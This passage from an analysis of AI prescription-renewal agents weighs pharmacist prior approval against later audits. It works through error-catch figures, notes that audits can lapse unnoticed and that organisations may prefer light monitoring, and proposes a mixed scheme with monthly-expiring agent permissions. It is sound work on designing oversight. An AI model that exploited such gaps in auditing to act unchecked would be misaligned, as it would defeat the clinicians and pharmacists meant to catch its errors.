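A board that wants to drop prior approval should decide which of the listed jobs the approver was actually doing. If the pharmacist mainly explained the tablets to confused patients, an audit won't replace her, even if it catches every error. If her main role was to show that a human took part, patients may lose very little.

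### The case for and against later review

The best argument for replacing prior approval is that staff could protect more people by spending the time elsewhere. Approving 10,000 renewals at two minutes each takes 333 hours a month. If pharmacists working at that speed catch 40% of serious errors, they stop eight of the 20. If the clinics hold only the 450 renewals with an unreadable document or an overdue blood test, pharmacists can spend ten minutes on each, and they stop seven errors in 75 hours. That leaves 258 hours, enough to audit about 1,550 more renewals, and the other 9,550 patients wouldn't have to wait.

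An audit can also lead to a repair, whereas a pharmacist who rejects one bad renewal without telling anyone protects only that patient.

But these figures partly reflect the decision to give the pharmacist two minutes per renewal. If she had ten minutes for each and caught 70% of serious errors, she would stop 14 of the 20, twice as many as the selective approach. That would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time pharmacists. An executive who says that human approval doesn't work may mean that the hospital won't pay for enough pharmacist time.

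Prior approval also fails more safely than an audit. If the pharmacists are off sick, the renewals stop and somebody complains within hours, whereas if nobody does the audit, the renewals continue and everything looks fine. A hospital short of money can therefore cut the audit without any patient noticing, at least for a while.

Reed and colleagues add that an organisation may have reasons not to monitor closely, because thorough monitoring produces evidence against it, while light monitoring lets it claim it didn't know. They also doubt how much reviewers can learn from one failure, because an agent may not behave the same way again. That objection is weaker for a fault like the unread letter, which the vendor reproduced within days, than for an odd remark that nobody can get a voice agent to repeat.

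Gaube and colleagues treat correcting single outputs and looking for patterns as separate layers of oversight. On that view, an audit cannot fully replace approval, because it looks for patterns rather than correcting single outputs.

The evidence favours a mixture, with prior approval for the cases where errors are common or where nobody could undo the harm, and later review for the rest:

| Decision | Arrangement |
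|---|---|
| Routine renewal with recent, readable results | Takes effect at once; random and flagged audits |
| Renewal with an unreadable document | Pharmacist approves first |
| Dose change within limits a clinician set for this patient | Takes effect at once; clinician sees it within a day |
| Refusal of a drug the patient is about to run out of | Pharmacist decides the same day |
| Chemotherapy dose, or stopping life support | Clinician decides, whatever the AI's error rate |

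The board can make the agent's permission to act alone expire every month, so that audits don't stop unnoticed. Someone outside the agent's team extends the permission after confirming that the audit took place and that no serious finding is overdue. If nobody extends it, the software goes back to sending every prescription renewal to a pharmacist.
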